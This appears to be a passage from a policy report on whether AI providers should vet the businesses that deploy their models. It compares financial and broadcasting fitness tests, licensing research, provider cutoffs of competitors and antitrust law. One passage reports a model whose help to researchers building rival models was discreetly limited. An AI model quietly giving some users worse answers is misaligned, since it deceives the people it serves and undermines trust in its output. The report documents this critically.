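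A gap of several months matters most in computer security, because it gives defenders a head start on repairs. Attack and defence both keep improving, so a lasting gap of six months would give defenders a lasting advantage, provided they use the time. Ament, Edelman and colleagues found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026) that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did so for six releases, for about $1,000 each. For flaws like these, keeping the newest closed models away from criminals no longer helps much, and Firefox's users would gain more from faster updates.

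The repair work may also take longer than the gap allows. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert discussed "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws that autumn. Lambert saw the strain on security teams as a sign that the system was working, but expected the rise in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

Delay helps less in biology. Someone trying to make a pathogen needs a certain level of help, and once an open-weight model can provide it, refusing that person a better closed model achieves very little. Vetting therefore could not prevent a catastrophe for long. Postponing one by half a year would still be valuable, and governments could use the time to improve disease surveillance or the checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA.

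For most deployers, the gap between open and closed models hardly matters. A talking bear or a homework tutor doesn't need this year's best model. Kumma gave some of its worst advice with a Mistral model, and the London researchers extracted personal details with modest open-weight ones. A toymaker that OpenAI refused today could download a far more capable model than any of these, and might save money. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reported in September that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on one index and cost 60 per cent as much.

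Switching to an open-weight model still takes some effort. The largest ones need expensive machines, which a five-person firm would probably rent from a hosting company, and that company could run its own checks. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year of their release. A firm with a good gaming computer can then run a model as capable as last year's frontier without anyone's approval.

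Once the tutor firm moves to another model, its old provider can no longer supervise it. If the founders are merely inexperienced, the children might therefore be safer with the firm accepted on conditions, such as a tested set of safety instructions and closer monitoring for the first few months. But the provider should refuse a founder who wants to harm children, even though an open-weight model is available, and should tell the police, who can act against the founder whichever model the firm uses.

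## What fitness tests have achieved in finance and broadcasting

British financial firms have needed a regulator's approval for decades, so there is a long record of how a fitness test works in practice. The regulators make modest claims for the test. "We do not operate a zero-failure regime," said Sarah Rapson, then the Financial Conduct Authority's head of authorisations, in the 2018 speech *Outlining the FCA’s approach to authorisation*.

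### How many applicants the FCA turns away

In the year to March 2025, 1,109 of 1,784 applications from new firms succeeded, or 62 per cent, according to the FCA's *Theme 1*, a page of official statistics. For senior managers, 6,252 of 6,780 applications succeeded, or 92 per cent. Most of the unsuccessful applicants withdrew rather than being refused.

Withdrawn applications are hard to interpret, because a firm might give up after an official asks about a founder's bankruptcy or because its investors have changed their minds. The FCA may therefore stop more unfit firms than it refuses. It presumably also deters others from applying, and nobody can count those.

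The pass rate depends on how strict the regulator is as well as on the applicants. Earlier this decade the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said that one in five firms failed to win authorisation at first, up from one in 14 the year before (Steves, *FCA’s Nikhil Rathi*). Withdrawals have since fallen, from 809 in 2023/24 to 389 in 2025/26, according to the FCA's *Theme 1* page for the later year. The FCA credits clearer guidance and more meetings with firms before they apply.

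The FCA approved 13 cryptocurrency firms in the year to April 2026, more than twice as many as in 2024, while rejections fell from nine to one in a year. City AM's *Cryptoasset approvals surge as FCA softens stance* attributes this to a change of attitude at the regulator, though weaker firms may also have stopped applying. If the change of attitude is the reason, some firms rejected in 2025 might have passed a year later.

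The test can also improve a firm without rejecting it. *Screening for success* (Howard, 2026) describes an energy company that wanted to offer long-term payment plans for heat pumps. Customers could have remained liable after moving house, and the company's advertising didn't make this clear. The FCA held up the application until the company had corrected its website. An AI provider could likewise hold up a firm's application until the firm had added missing safety instructions to its system prompt.

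All this takes time. The FCA's *Authorisations operating service metrics Q4 2025/26* gives these figures for new firms between January and March 2026, in calendar days from application to decision:

| Type of firm | A quarter decided within | Half decided within | Three-quarters decided within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer investments | 197 | 241 | 303 |
| Wholesale finance | 126 | 209 | 270 |
| Insurance | 149 | 170 | 215 |
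| Credit and lending, limited permission | 98 | 124 | 151 |
| Other credit and lending | 94 | 140 | 215 |

Senior managers wait less, a median of 28 days according to Howard. The FCA is trying to decide complete applications from new firms within four months instead of six. Even so, the tutor firm could lose a school term, and might rewrite its system prompt dozens of times before it got an answer. Britain is planning a partial remedy, a provisional licence that would let a new firm trade under close supervision for up to 18 months while it worked towards the full standard. Such a licence would suit a tutor firm that could start with fifty pupils.

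Firms that pass can still behave badly. In its *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026), the FCA expects a compensation scheme to return £7.5 billion to customers of motor lenders, all of which needed a licence to lend. This shows that a whole industry of approved firms can adopt the same bad practice, which a check on each firm's honesty at entry is poorly suited to catching. Licensing may still have helped, because unlicensed lenders might have done worse.

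### Why the old approval regime failed

The strongest evidence of a British fitness test failing comes from the 2008 financial crisis. Under the Approved Persons Regime, people needed the regulator's approval before taking certain jobs in finance, and those who ran the banks that collapsed had it. The government's cash outlay on rescuing banks peaked at £133 billion, more than £2,000 for every person in the country.

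The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' *Changing banking for good* (2013) concluded that the regime for approving bankers had created "a largely illusory impression of regulatory control over individuals". The regime mainly controlled who could take a job, and the regulator did little to hold people to account afterwards.

Several other faults made this worse. Banks didn't have to say who was responsible for what, so when a bank failed, its executives could blame a committee or plead ignorance. The regime also left out many of the people involved in rigging Libor, an interest rate used in contracts around the world. The regulator rarely punished anyone senior. By the time the commission reported, the regulator had fined and banned only one director of HBOS, a bank that had to be rescued. He was Peter Cummings.

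The commission wanted each important responsibility to belong to a named person, whose fitness would be judged by supervisors who knew the bank rather than by an isolated unit ticking boxes. It did not ask for more frequent tests, because it thought periodic reviews of every senior banker's status would be "unduly onerous" for both sides. But it warned that it would be a disaster if the new system became another one-off check at entry.

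A provider that examined the tutor's founders in September and never looked at the tutor again would be repeating the old mistake.

### The Senior Managers Regime

The replacement, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, began with banks in March 2016 and covered most other financial firms by the end of 2019. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. New employers must ask for references covering the previous six years, so that they learn of a bad record at an earlier firm. Regulators also approve fewer people, to concentrate on those who make the decisions. At banks and insurers, the number of approved posts fell from about 14,800 to about 7,850.

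The main official review is the *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. In the PRA's survey, 94 per cent of senior managers said the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better.

That is a striking number, but respondents were giving their own regulator their opinion of its rules, and the PRA itself advised caution. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, adds that the survey covered fewer than a tenth of the roughly 1,500 institutions the PRA regulates. Somewhat better evidence comes from the Banking Standards Board, an industry-funded body that surveyed bank employees. The share who believed that their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019. Banks were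 under other pressures to improve in those years, so the regime may explain only part of the rise.

The entry test hardly ever led to a refusal. In the year to September 2020 the PRA received 1,360 applications for senior posts and approved 1,146, while firms withdrew 98. (Some decisions fell in a different year from the application.) It had never formally rejected a candidate. It interviewed about 5 per cent of candidates and considered the process an effective screen. The figures are consistent with banks having learned not to put forward anyone doubtful, but also with a test that nearly anyone could pass.

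Punishment was rare too. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years of SMCR* (2020) reported that the FCA had closed 11 of the 34 without action and imposed only one fine. Over a similar period, firms told the PRA of only 16 cases in which they had disciplined a senior manager for breaking its conduct rules, a number the PRA called modest.

Yet *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025), an academic study, found that the lack of punishment appeared to matter little except as a signal. Bankers interviewed for research described by Oxford Law Blogs (2024) said the regime had made decisions more conscientious and better documented. Some also complained of managers who "lawyer up" and avoid risks for fear of blame. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* describes a survey of 60 senior managers by UK Finance, the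 banks' trade association, which found more caution at the top but less evidence of change among other staff.

If these accounts are right, the regime helped mainly by making a particular person responsible for each problem, and rather little by keeping people out. That strengthens the case for having each deployer name a responsible director.

Britain now seems to be keeping named responsibilities but cutting back fitness checks. In the UK government's consultation on the 2026 reforms, firms with many certified staff described thousands of repeated assessments a year, and several respondents called the certificate a formality. A small minority thought certification strengthened accountability below senior management and feared that standards would diverge without it, particularly at smaller firms. EconoTimes reported that the FCA expects the regulators' October proposals, which would end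 certification, to save firms £229.9 million a year.

These reforms are weak evidence that the certificates did no good, because the government had already promised to halve the regime's burden to help the economy grow, and many respondents were firms that bear the cost. Still, ten years of annual certificates produced little evidence in their favour.

### Whether past misconduct predicts more of it

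A fitness test based on past conduct assumes that people who have behaved badly are more likely to do so again. The best-known evidence comes from the United States, where a public register lists customer complaints, regulatory penalties and dismissals for anyone who sells securities. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used the register in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) to follow every registered financial adviser in the country from 2005 to 2015.

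About 7 per cent of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those had more than one offence. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those who did found work at another advisory firm within a year, often one that employed other offenders.

Past misconduct helps predict new misconduct, at least among financial advisers, but a fitness test based on it prevents less than one might hope. Advisers with a record were about five times as likely to offend as the average adviser. Since only about 0.6 per cent of all advisers committed misconduct in any one year, the rate among those with a record was still only around 3 per cent. They made up 7 per cent of advisers and so accounted for about 35 per cent of new misconduct. Barring them all would have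 left nearly two-thirds of it in place, even if their replacements had all been honest.

A customer who looks up an adviser and finds an old complaint may also be quicker to complain, which could account for some of the difference.

For the businesses that customise AI models, an equivalent study would be impossible today, because providers publish no record of the deployers they suspend.

### Two American rule changes

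Most of the evidence so far counts decisions or compares an industry before and after a reform, so it cannot show what would have happened without the test. Two American studies come closer to showing this because a change in the rules treated otherwise similar advisers differently.

In 2010 the organisers of a qualifying exam for investment advisers cut the share of questions on rules and ethics and added more technical ones. In *Can Ethics Be Taught?* (2020), Zachary Kowaleski, Andrew Sutherland and Felix Vetter compared people who had passed the two versions and worked for the same employer in the same place. Those who had taken the version with more ethics were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. This is encouraging for competence tests, because it suggests that what applicants have to learn can affect how they behave later. A provider could easily set the tutor firm a short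 exam on child safety, but nobody knows whether it would have the same effect on a software company.

The other change concerned supervision after entry. In 2012 a new law moved medium-sized advisory firms from the federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, to state regulators. *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (2019), by Ben Charoenwong, Alan Kwan and Tarik Umar, found that the likelihood of client complaints rose at these firms by 30 to 40 per cent of the usual rate, compared with firms that stayed under federal supervision. Complaints rose more in states whose regulators had fewer resources, and among advisers who had attracted complaints before.

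These firms were already in the business, so a difference in entry checks can't explain the rise, but weaker supervision probably can. The parliamentary commission had used less rigorous methods to reach a similar conclusion about British banks.

### Three Ofcom decisions

Three decisions by Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, show how differently cases about who may hold a licence can turn out.

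The most famous case concerned BSkyB, a satellite broadcaster. News Corporation owned 39 per cent of it and also owned the *News of the World*, a newspaper whose staff had hacked into people's voicemail. James Murdoch had run News Corporation's British newspapers while the scandal was coming to light, and had also chaired BSkyB. In September 2012, after more than a year's work, Ofcom decided that BSkyB was still fit to hold its licences.

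Ofcom said Murdoch's conduct at the newspapers had repeatedly fallen short of what it would expect of a chief executive and chairman. But it did not find enough evidence to conclude that he had deliberately done wrong. It had no evidence that BSkyB had taken part in the hacking, and BSkyB had a good record of following the broadcasting rules. Ofcom left itself free to reconsider if new evidence appeared.

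Ofcom could reach such a detailed judgement because a public inquiry, a parliamentary committee and lawsuits by the victims had already produced much of the evidence. An AI provider vetting a five-person tutoring firm will have no public inquiry to draw on.

In February 2021 Ofcom revoked the British licence for CGTN, a Chinese state-owned English-language news channel. It found that the licence holder, Star China Media, only distributed the channel and had no editorial control over it, whereas the law requires a licence holder to control the service. CGTN's owners asked to transfer the licence to another company. Ofcom refused, partly because the Chinese Communist Party ultimately controlled that company, and British law bars political bodies from holding such licences. Ofcom did not base the revocation on whether CGTN was fit and proper, although people often cite it as a fitness case.

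Asking who controlled the programmes therefore led to a ban that a judgement of character might have taken years to reach. An AI provider could similarly ask a reseller who writes the system prompts. But the ban was less effective than it looked. Within about a month the French regulator accepted that CGTN fell under its jurisdiction, and a European agreement on cross-border television then gave the channel a way back to British viewers.

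RT, the Russian state-funded channel, is the only one of the three cases in which Ofcom found a broadcaster unfit. Ofcom revoked RT's licence on 18 March 2022, about three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, without waiting to finish the 29 investigations it had opened into whether the channel's coverage of the war was impartial. It reasoned that RT could not obey the British rules, because the Russian state funded it and a new Russian law made it a crime to depart from the official account of the war. RT also had a bad record, including a £200,000 fine in 2019 for breaking the impartiality rules.

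In RT's case, Ofcom acted quickly, based on a prediction about how the channel would behave. It had unusually good evidence for that prediction, because anyone could record the programmes and the relevant Russian law was public. The decision had little practical effect because European sanctions had already taken RT off British screens.

### RKO General

American broadcasters have rarely lost a licence over their character. The best-known exception is RKO General, which owned television stations in Boston, New York and Los Angeles, as well as radio stations. Its parent, the tyre maker General Tire, had made improper payments abroad and pressed its suppliers to advertise on RKO's stations.

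A rival company challenged RKO's Los Angeles licence in 1965. The Federal Communications Commission voted four to three in 1980 to take away all three of RKO's television licences. In 1981 an appeals court upheld only the loss of the Boston licence, because RKO had not been candid with the commission, and told the commission to reconsider the other two. Congress then helped RKO keep the New York station by passing a law that guaranteed a new licence if the station moved to New Jersey.

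In 1987 a judge at the commission found RKO unfit to hold its 14 remaining licences, partly for dealing dishonestly with advertisers. But the commission let RKO settle with its challengers and sell the stations, so it left broadcasting with a lot of money. RKO had lied to the commission and still kept most of its licences for more than twenty years. Other broadcasters could reasonably have concluded that the commission was unlikely to take theirs.

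The case took so long partly because of the protections that make a fitness test fair. RKO was entitled to hearings, reasons and an appeal, and it could afford lawyers who made full use of them.

### What an AI provider would lack

Supervising many firms takes a large staff. The FCA regulates about 35,500 firms and had 5,419 full-time staff in 2025/26, or one for every six or seven firms. A provider with a million deployers would need more than 150,000 staff to match that ratio. The comparison is unfair to the provider, since the FCA also writes rules and watches the stock market, and a bank takes more work to supervise than a homework tutor. But even at a tenth of the FCA's ratio, the provider would need about 15,000 staff. If it vetted only makers of products for children and there were 5,000 of them, it would need about 760 staff at the FCA's ratio, or a medium-sized department of about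 76 at a tenth of it.

Deployers also change faster than banks or broadcasters. Ofcom's licence holders usually run the same kind of channel for years, whereas the tutor firm could become a counselling service over a weekend.

A provider would also have less public information to work with. Anyone could watch RT and complain about it, but the tutor's conversations are private, and a nine-year-old is unlikely to complain to a regulator.

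A provider that sees a deployer's traffic knows more about the deployer's conversations with customers than the FCA usually knows about a bank's. It can also act faster, because the FCA has to follow a legal procedure. The FCA still cancelled 1,264 firms' authorisations in 2025/26, though some of those firms had probably just stopped using their permission, so the number overstates how many it punished.

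The threat of withdrawal is also weaker in AI than in finance. A firm that loses its FCA authorisation can't lawfully carry on the same business in Britain under another regulator, whereas a deployer dropped by one provider can switch to another provider's model, much as CGTN went to France. Some firms also avoid the FCA's checks by never applying, and in 2025/26 it issued 2,329 warnings about businesses that appeared to be unauthorised or fraudulent. But the FCA can ask a court to stop those businesses, and a provider has no equivalent power.

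## Whether vetting would entrench large firms

Vetting newcomers also affects competition, because firms that have already passed keep customers whom a newcomer might have won. If a model provider does the vetting, it may be competing with the applicant. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released study modes for their own chatbots, so the homework-tutor firm would be describing its plans to a rival. A public regulator would not have that conflict of interest, but established firms may lobby it into setting a test that suits them, which economists call regulatory capture.

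### How established firms can capture a regulator

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run for its benefit, rather than mainly to protect the public. An industry with enough political power can get subsidies or fixed prices from the state, but it will also try to control who may enter. One of Stigler's examples was the American airline regulator, which had not let any new major airline start since 1938.

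The industry tends to win because each of its members has more at stake than each customer. Suppose a strict fitness test let ten approved companies charge a million families £2 a year more for AI tutoring. Each company would gain £200,000 a year, enough to pay for a lobbyist, but a family would be unlikely to write to its MP over £2.

Regulators also depend on companies for knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, officials know less than the industry, and a few companies hold most of the resources. An official who had to define good internal controls for deployers would probably ask a company like Salesforce, and might then require a compliance department like Salesforce's.

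Stigler overstated the case, though. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although his article has become identified with it. An essay on ProMarket, the University of Chicago Stigler Center's publication, lists overclaiming first among the article's five main weaknesses. The theory also does not easily explain why Congress opened the airline industry to new companies in 1978, although most of the big airlines opposed it.

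People who work on AI policy seem to worry about a different kind of capture. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, 13 mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews can't show how often companies succeed, but they suggest that a captured fitness test might be too easy rather than too hard. Large deployers would then get a certificate that reassured parents without anyone having looked closely at their products.

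Ball doubts that technology companies are the main danger, because they have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. Ball expects more pressure from the people AI might replace, including those in education, healthcare and law. Textbook publishers, for instance, might ask the regulator to require every firm that sells an AI tutor to employ a qualified teacher. The rule would sound reasonable, but a five-person firm might not be able to afford the teacher.

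### What occupational licensing has done

The best evidence on entry rules comes from American states, which license different jobs and set different standards for the same job. A White House review in 2015 found that licensing raised prices by 3 to 16 per cent. In *How Much of Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?* (2019), Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared workers on either side of state borders and estimated that a licence reduced the number of people in an occupation by 17 to 27 per cent.

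Customers do not reliably get better service in return. Only two of the 12 studies of quality in the White House review found an improvement. Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle examined the dental records of new Air Force recruits and found that those from states with stricter licensing of dentists had no better teeth, although dentists there charged more. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020), by Chiara Farronato and colleagues, studied an online marketplace for home repairs and found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices and fewer competing bids, but not with more satisfied customers.

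Midwives are an important exception. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), Mark Anderson and colleagues found that early twentieth-century laws requiring midwives to be licensed cut maternal deaths by about 7 per cent. Many midwives at the time had little training, and mothers could not easily tell whether their midwife knew how to prevent infection. Customers can notice a bad repair much more easily, and it is usually easier to fix.

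Nine-year-olds can't judge an AI tutor well, so in that respect it is closer to midwifery than to plumbing. The comparison is inexact because many occupational licences require months or years of training. Checking a firm's record and procedures would take far less time, so it should keep out fewer people.

### Providers that cut off competitors

In May 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay about $3 billion for Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool offered Anthropic's Claude. In early June, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to older Claude models with less than five days' notice, and did not supply the new Claude 4 models directly. Windsurf wanted to pay for full capacity, but Anthropic refused, according to the news digest *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*.

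Anthropic said it had limited computing capacity and wanted to keep it for lasting partners. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan then confirmed that OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf was the main reason for cutting Windsurf's access, and said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*. The American Bazaar reported that competing coding tools, including Cursor and GitHub Copilot, seemed to have direct access to Claude 4 at launch. OpenAI's purchase later collapsed, another start-up bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored its access. Windsurf's prospective owner had changed much more than its tool, so Anthropic's decision was mostly about competition, although limited capacity may have contributed.

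That August, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Anthropic had learned OpenAI's engineers were using its coding tool, Claude Code, before the launch of GPT-5. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* reported that Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its service to build a competing product. OpenAI replied that it was comparing Claude with its own models in areas such as coding and safety, which it called "industry standard". Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, according to The American Bazaar. The rule Anthropic enforced protects it from competition. It is not clear from either company's statements whether OpenAI was doing more than testing.

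Disputes over outside tools continued in January 2026, when Anthropic stopped tools such as the open-source OpenCode from running on its flat-rate Claude subscriptions. Anthropic said the tools broke its terms and produced unusual traffic that made faults hard to diagnose. Programmers could still use them through the API, but heavy users would pay considerably more than for Claude Code on a subscription. Anthropic therefore had technical, financial and competitive reasons to block the tools.

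A provider can also accept a customer but give it worse service without telling it. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a policy that discreetly limited the model's help to researchers building competing models, and was withdrawing that policy by 11 June, according to Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had aimed the limits at Chinese AI companies, but that the fiercest complaints came from Western researchers. Security and competition are hard to separate here, because a Chinese company that copies Claude is also a rival. A small deployer that got worse answers for such a reason might blame its own system prompt.

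The closest case to a fitness test was OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX, which had bought the coding tool Cursor. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had violated contracts before. It said one of them, Twitter, had broken a contract with OpenAI itself.

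A financial regulator might well consider the same kind of evidence. But OpenAI also sells its own coding tool, Codex, and Musk had sued the company. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division. On 3 December, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reported a new deal that kept OpenAI's models in Cursor, now called Grok Build. Musk still controlled SpaceX, and an outsider can't tell whether the new terms dealt with OpenAI's doubts or those doubts had been partly a bargaining position.

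In these cases, the providers mostly cited ownership, contract terms, capacity and rival models rather than harm to the tools' users. SpaceX could bargain, and Windsurf found other companies to run the older Claude models. The homework-tutor firm would have less to bargain with, though it is also much less likely to worry OpenAI.

### What a check would cost a small firm

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) offers some real prices. Until 2022 it charged most new firms £1,500, £5,000 or £25,000 to apply, depending on how complex their business was. It has since adopted a scale with more steps. Suppose the tutor firm paid £5,000 and spent 200 hours on the application, at £50 an hour. The total would be £15,000. The table shows how much that would matter to tutoring companies of different sizes if each charged £60 per pupil per year:

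| Pupils | Yearly sales | Application cost as a share of sales | Cost per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | £300,000 | 5% | £3.00 |
| 100,000 | £6 million | 0.25% | 15p |
| 5 million | £300 million | 0.005% | 0.3p |

A regulator would probably ask more of the largest company. But even if its application cost ten times as much, it would pay only 3p per pupil.

The wait could do more damage than the fee. Half of the FCA's recent decisions on ordinary lenders took more than 140 days. If the tutor's five employees cost £250,000 a year, the firm would spend about £96,000 on them in 140 days. With £40,000 in the bank and no sales, it would run out of money after 58 days. The founders could work unpaid or apply before they had finished the product, but both options favour founders with savings or rich investors. A large company can use revenue from its other products to pay its team during the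 wait.

A provider could be far quicker. In 2020, OpenAI typically answered applicants within two business days. Lower fees would also help a little. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, charges small businesses about a quarter of its standard fee for reviewing many medical devices.

Some evidence from finance and software suggests that fixed costs push small firms out. The economist Sam Peltzman argues that the high costs of Dodd-Frank, America's 2010 banking reforms, led many smaller banks to leave the industry, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, found that the EU's 2018 privacy law drove about a third of apps from Google's store and halved the arrival of new ones. Some of those apps may have handled personal data badly, so losing them may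 have been a benefit. But the fall in new apps suggests that the law also discouraged developers who had done nothing wrong.

A certificate could also help a small firm, since a school that had never heard of the tutor might trust an official approval. Farronato and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because they found that customers in the home-repair marketplace paid close attention to prices and reviews but very little to whether a worker had a licence. Schools may be more careful, because they have to answer to parents.

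### Refusals, blacklists and competition law

American law generally lets a company choose its customers. A monopolist sometimes has to deal with a rival, but the Supreme Court took a narrow view of that duty in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). While OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell competing models, no provider obviously has a monopoly. A deployer refused by one of them would therefore have a weak case, even if the provider was protecting its own product.

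European law goes somewhat further, but it too applies only to companies that dominate a market. In 2025 the EU's highest court considered Google's refusal to let an app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, its system for car dashboards. The court held that because Google had opened the system to outside developers, the refusal could be unlawful even if the app could survive without access, unless Google had a good reason, such as security. AI providers also open their APIs to outsiders, so if a court found a provider dominant, the provider would need more than a vague mention of safety to justify a refusal.

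Competitors that agree to refuse a customer run a much greater antitrust risk than a company that does so on its own. In the 1930s, American dress designers kept lists of shops that sold copies of their designs and agreed not to supply those shops. The Supreme Court ruled this illegal in 1941, even though the designers said they were only fighting piracy. AI providers that jointly refused every company suspected of copying their models could be challenged on similar grounds.

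Providers take less legal risk by sharing facts about customers than by agreeing whom to supply. In 1925 the same court allowed cement makers to exchange information about customers who were abusing their contracts, because each maker remained free to decide whom to supply. By analogy, OpenAI could tell Anthropic that it had suspended a toymaker after its bear talked to children about sex, provided that Anthropic then decided for itself what to do. A rule requiring every provider to ban any business that one of them had banned would be much harder to defend.

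American companies currently lack official guidance on when competitors may collaborate. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) explains that the Biden administration withdrew the government's guidelines at the end of its term, and that the two agencies asked for views on new guidance in February 2026. In July they were still working on a replacement, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

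On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over cooperation in the name of safety, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that much of the case concerns 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to slow down together and leaders of the other three publicly agreed. The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own and object only to an agreement. The same distinction would matter if providers refused to serve certain deployers. Public support for an essay is fairly weak evidence of a deal, so the case may fail without settling how far providers can cooperate.

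Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said companies need not wait for one. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that sought safety rules and antitrust exemptions together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the Trump administration used that term for the companies' request in October. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. The request is some evidence against Ball's 2025 view that technology companies seldom ask for such protection.

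*AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, November 2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. Several suggested letters in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a particular plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards and calling them safety measures. Another cited a 1978 case in which engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not show which expert gave which answer, and it asked about slowing AI rather than vetting customers. Still, providers that wanted to share a list of banned deployers could ask for the same kind of letter before they started.

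### Keeping the examiner honest

Published criteria would let the tutor firm prepare and make it harder for a provider to invent an objection, but they would not necessarily make the test fair. The criteria could include a rule against supplying competitors, as 16 of the 30 usage policies that Klyman compared already did. For the test to be fair, they would also have to exclude reasons unrelated to fitness, such as a takeover by a rival.

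Giving firms reasons and a chance to appeal would improve on OpenAI's practice of not explaining individual decisions. Windsurf did get reasons, but it still didn't get access to Claude 4. An appeal is useful only if someone outside the provider can overturn the decision soon enough. A firm with less than five days' notice could lose many of its customers before anyone heard its case. Unless users were in immediate danger, the provider could keep supplying the firm until the appeal ended. OpenAI gave Cursor 11 weeks' notice, which at least left time to negotiate or find another supplier.

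An independent examiner would keep the firm's plans away from the provider's product teams, but its impartiality would depend largely on who pays it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory wrongly, and the factories cut their pollution. An examiner that depended on OpenAI for its income might be too hard on OpenAI's rivals, and if deployers could choose their examiner, it might be too lenient with all of them. Random assignment and a common fund would reduce both risks.

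The examiner must also be independent of the industry. North Carolina let a board made up mostly of practising dentists regulate dentistry, and the board ordered cheaper teeth-whitening businesses to stop trading. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that competition law applied to the board, because its members were competing with those businesses and the state was not actively supervising it. If a state let AI providers run a joint fitness test, it would need officials who could overrule them. Even then, a certificate would help the tutor firm only if providers had to accept certified firms. Otherwise a provider could agree that the firm was fit and still refuse it for lack of capacity.

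A provider could also copy what it read in businesses' applications. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2020 that Amazon employees had used data about independent sellers to develop Amazon's own products, although company policy forbade this. Amazon said it would investigate. In 2022 it made a legally binding promise to the European Commission not to use sellers' private data in its competing retail business. An AI provider could similarly promise not to use applicants' information in competing products, store applications on a system that its product teams cannot open, and let an outside auditor check who had read them.

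Such a promise would have to cover the data in a customer's requests as well as its application form. When the tutor firm buys access directly, the provider already receives its system prompt and its pupils' questions with every request, and can see how fast the business is growing. The form would mainly add the founders' names and their plans for products they haven't launched, which would be less useful than the requests to a provider that wanted to copy the tutor.

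## Whether vetting restricts free expression

An organisation can use a customised chatbot to put its views to thousands of people a day. A church might build one that answers questions about scripture, and a campaign group might build one that argues against a new airport. If such groups must first pass a fitness test, an examiner decides who may speak in this way, and may be tempted to refuse groups whose opinions it dislikes.

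The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech against the government, including states and cities, but not against private companies. If OpenAI refused the campaign group because OpenAI's managers wanted the airport, the group would have no First Amendment claim. But if a state required the group to pass a test, or an official pressed OpenAI to refuse it, a court could intervene.

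### What American courts require of a speech licence

In law, a prior restraint is a rule that requires permission before speech. American judges distrust such rules more than penalties imposed afterwards, because a refusal keeps the public from ever hearing what the speaker had to say.

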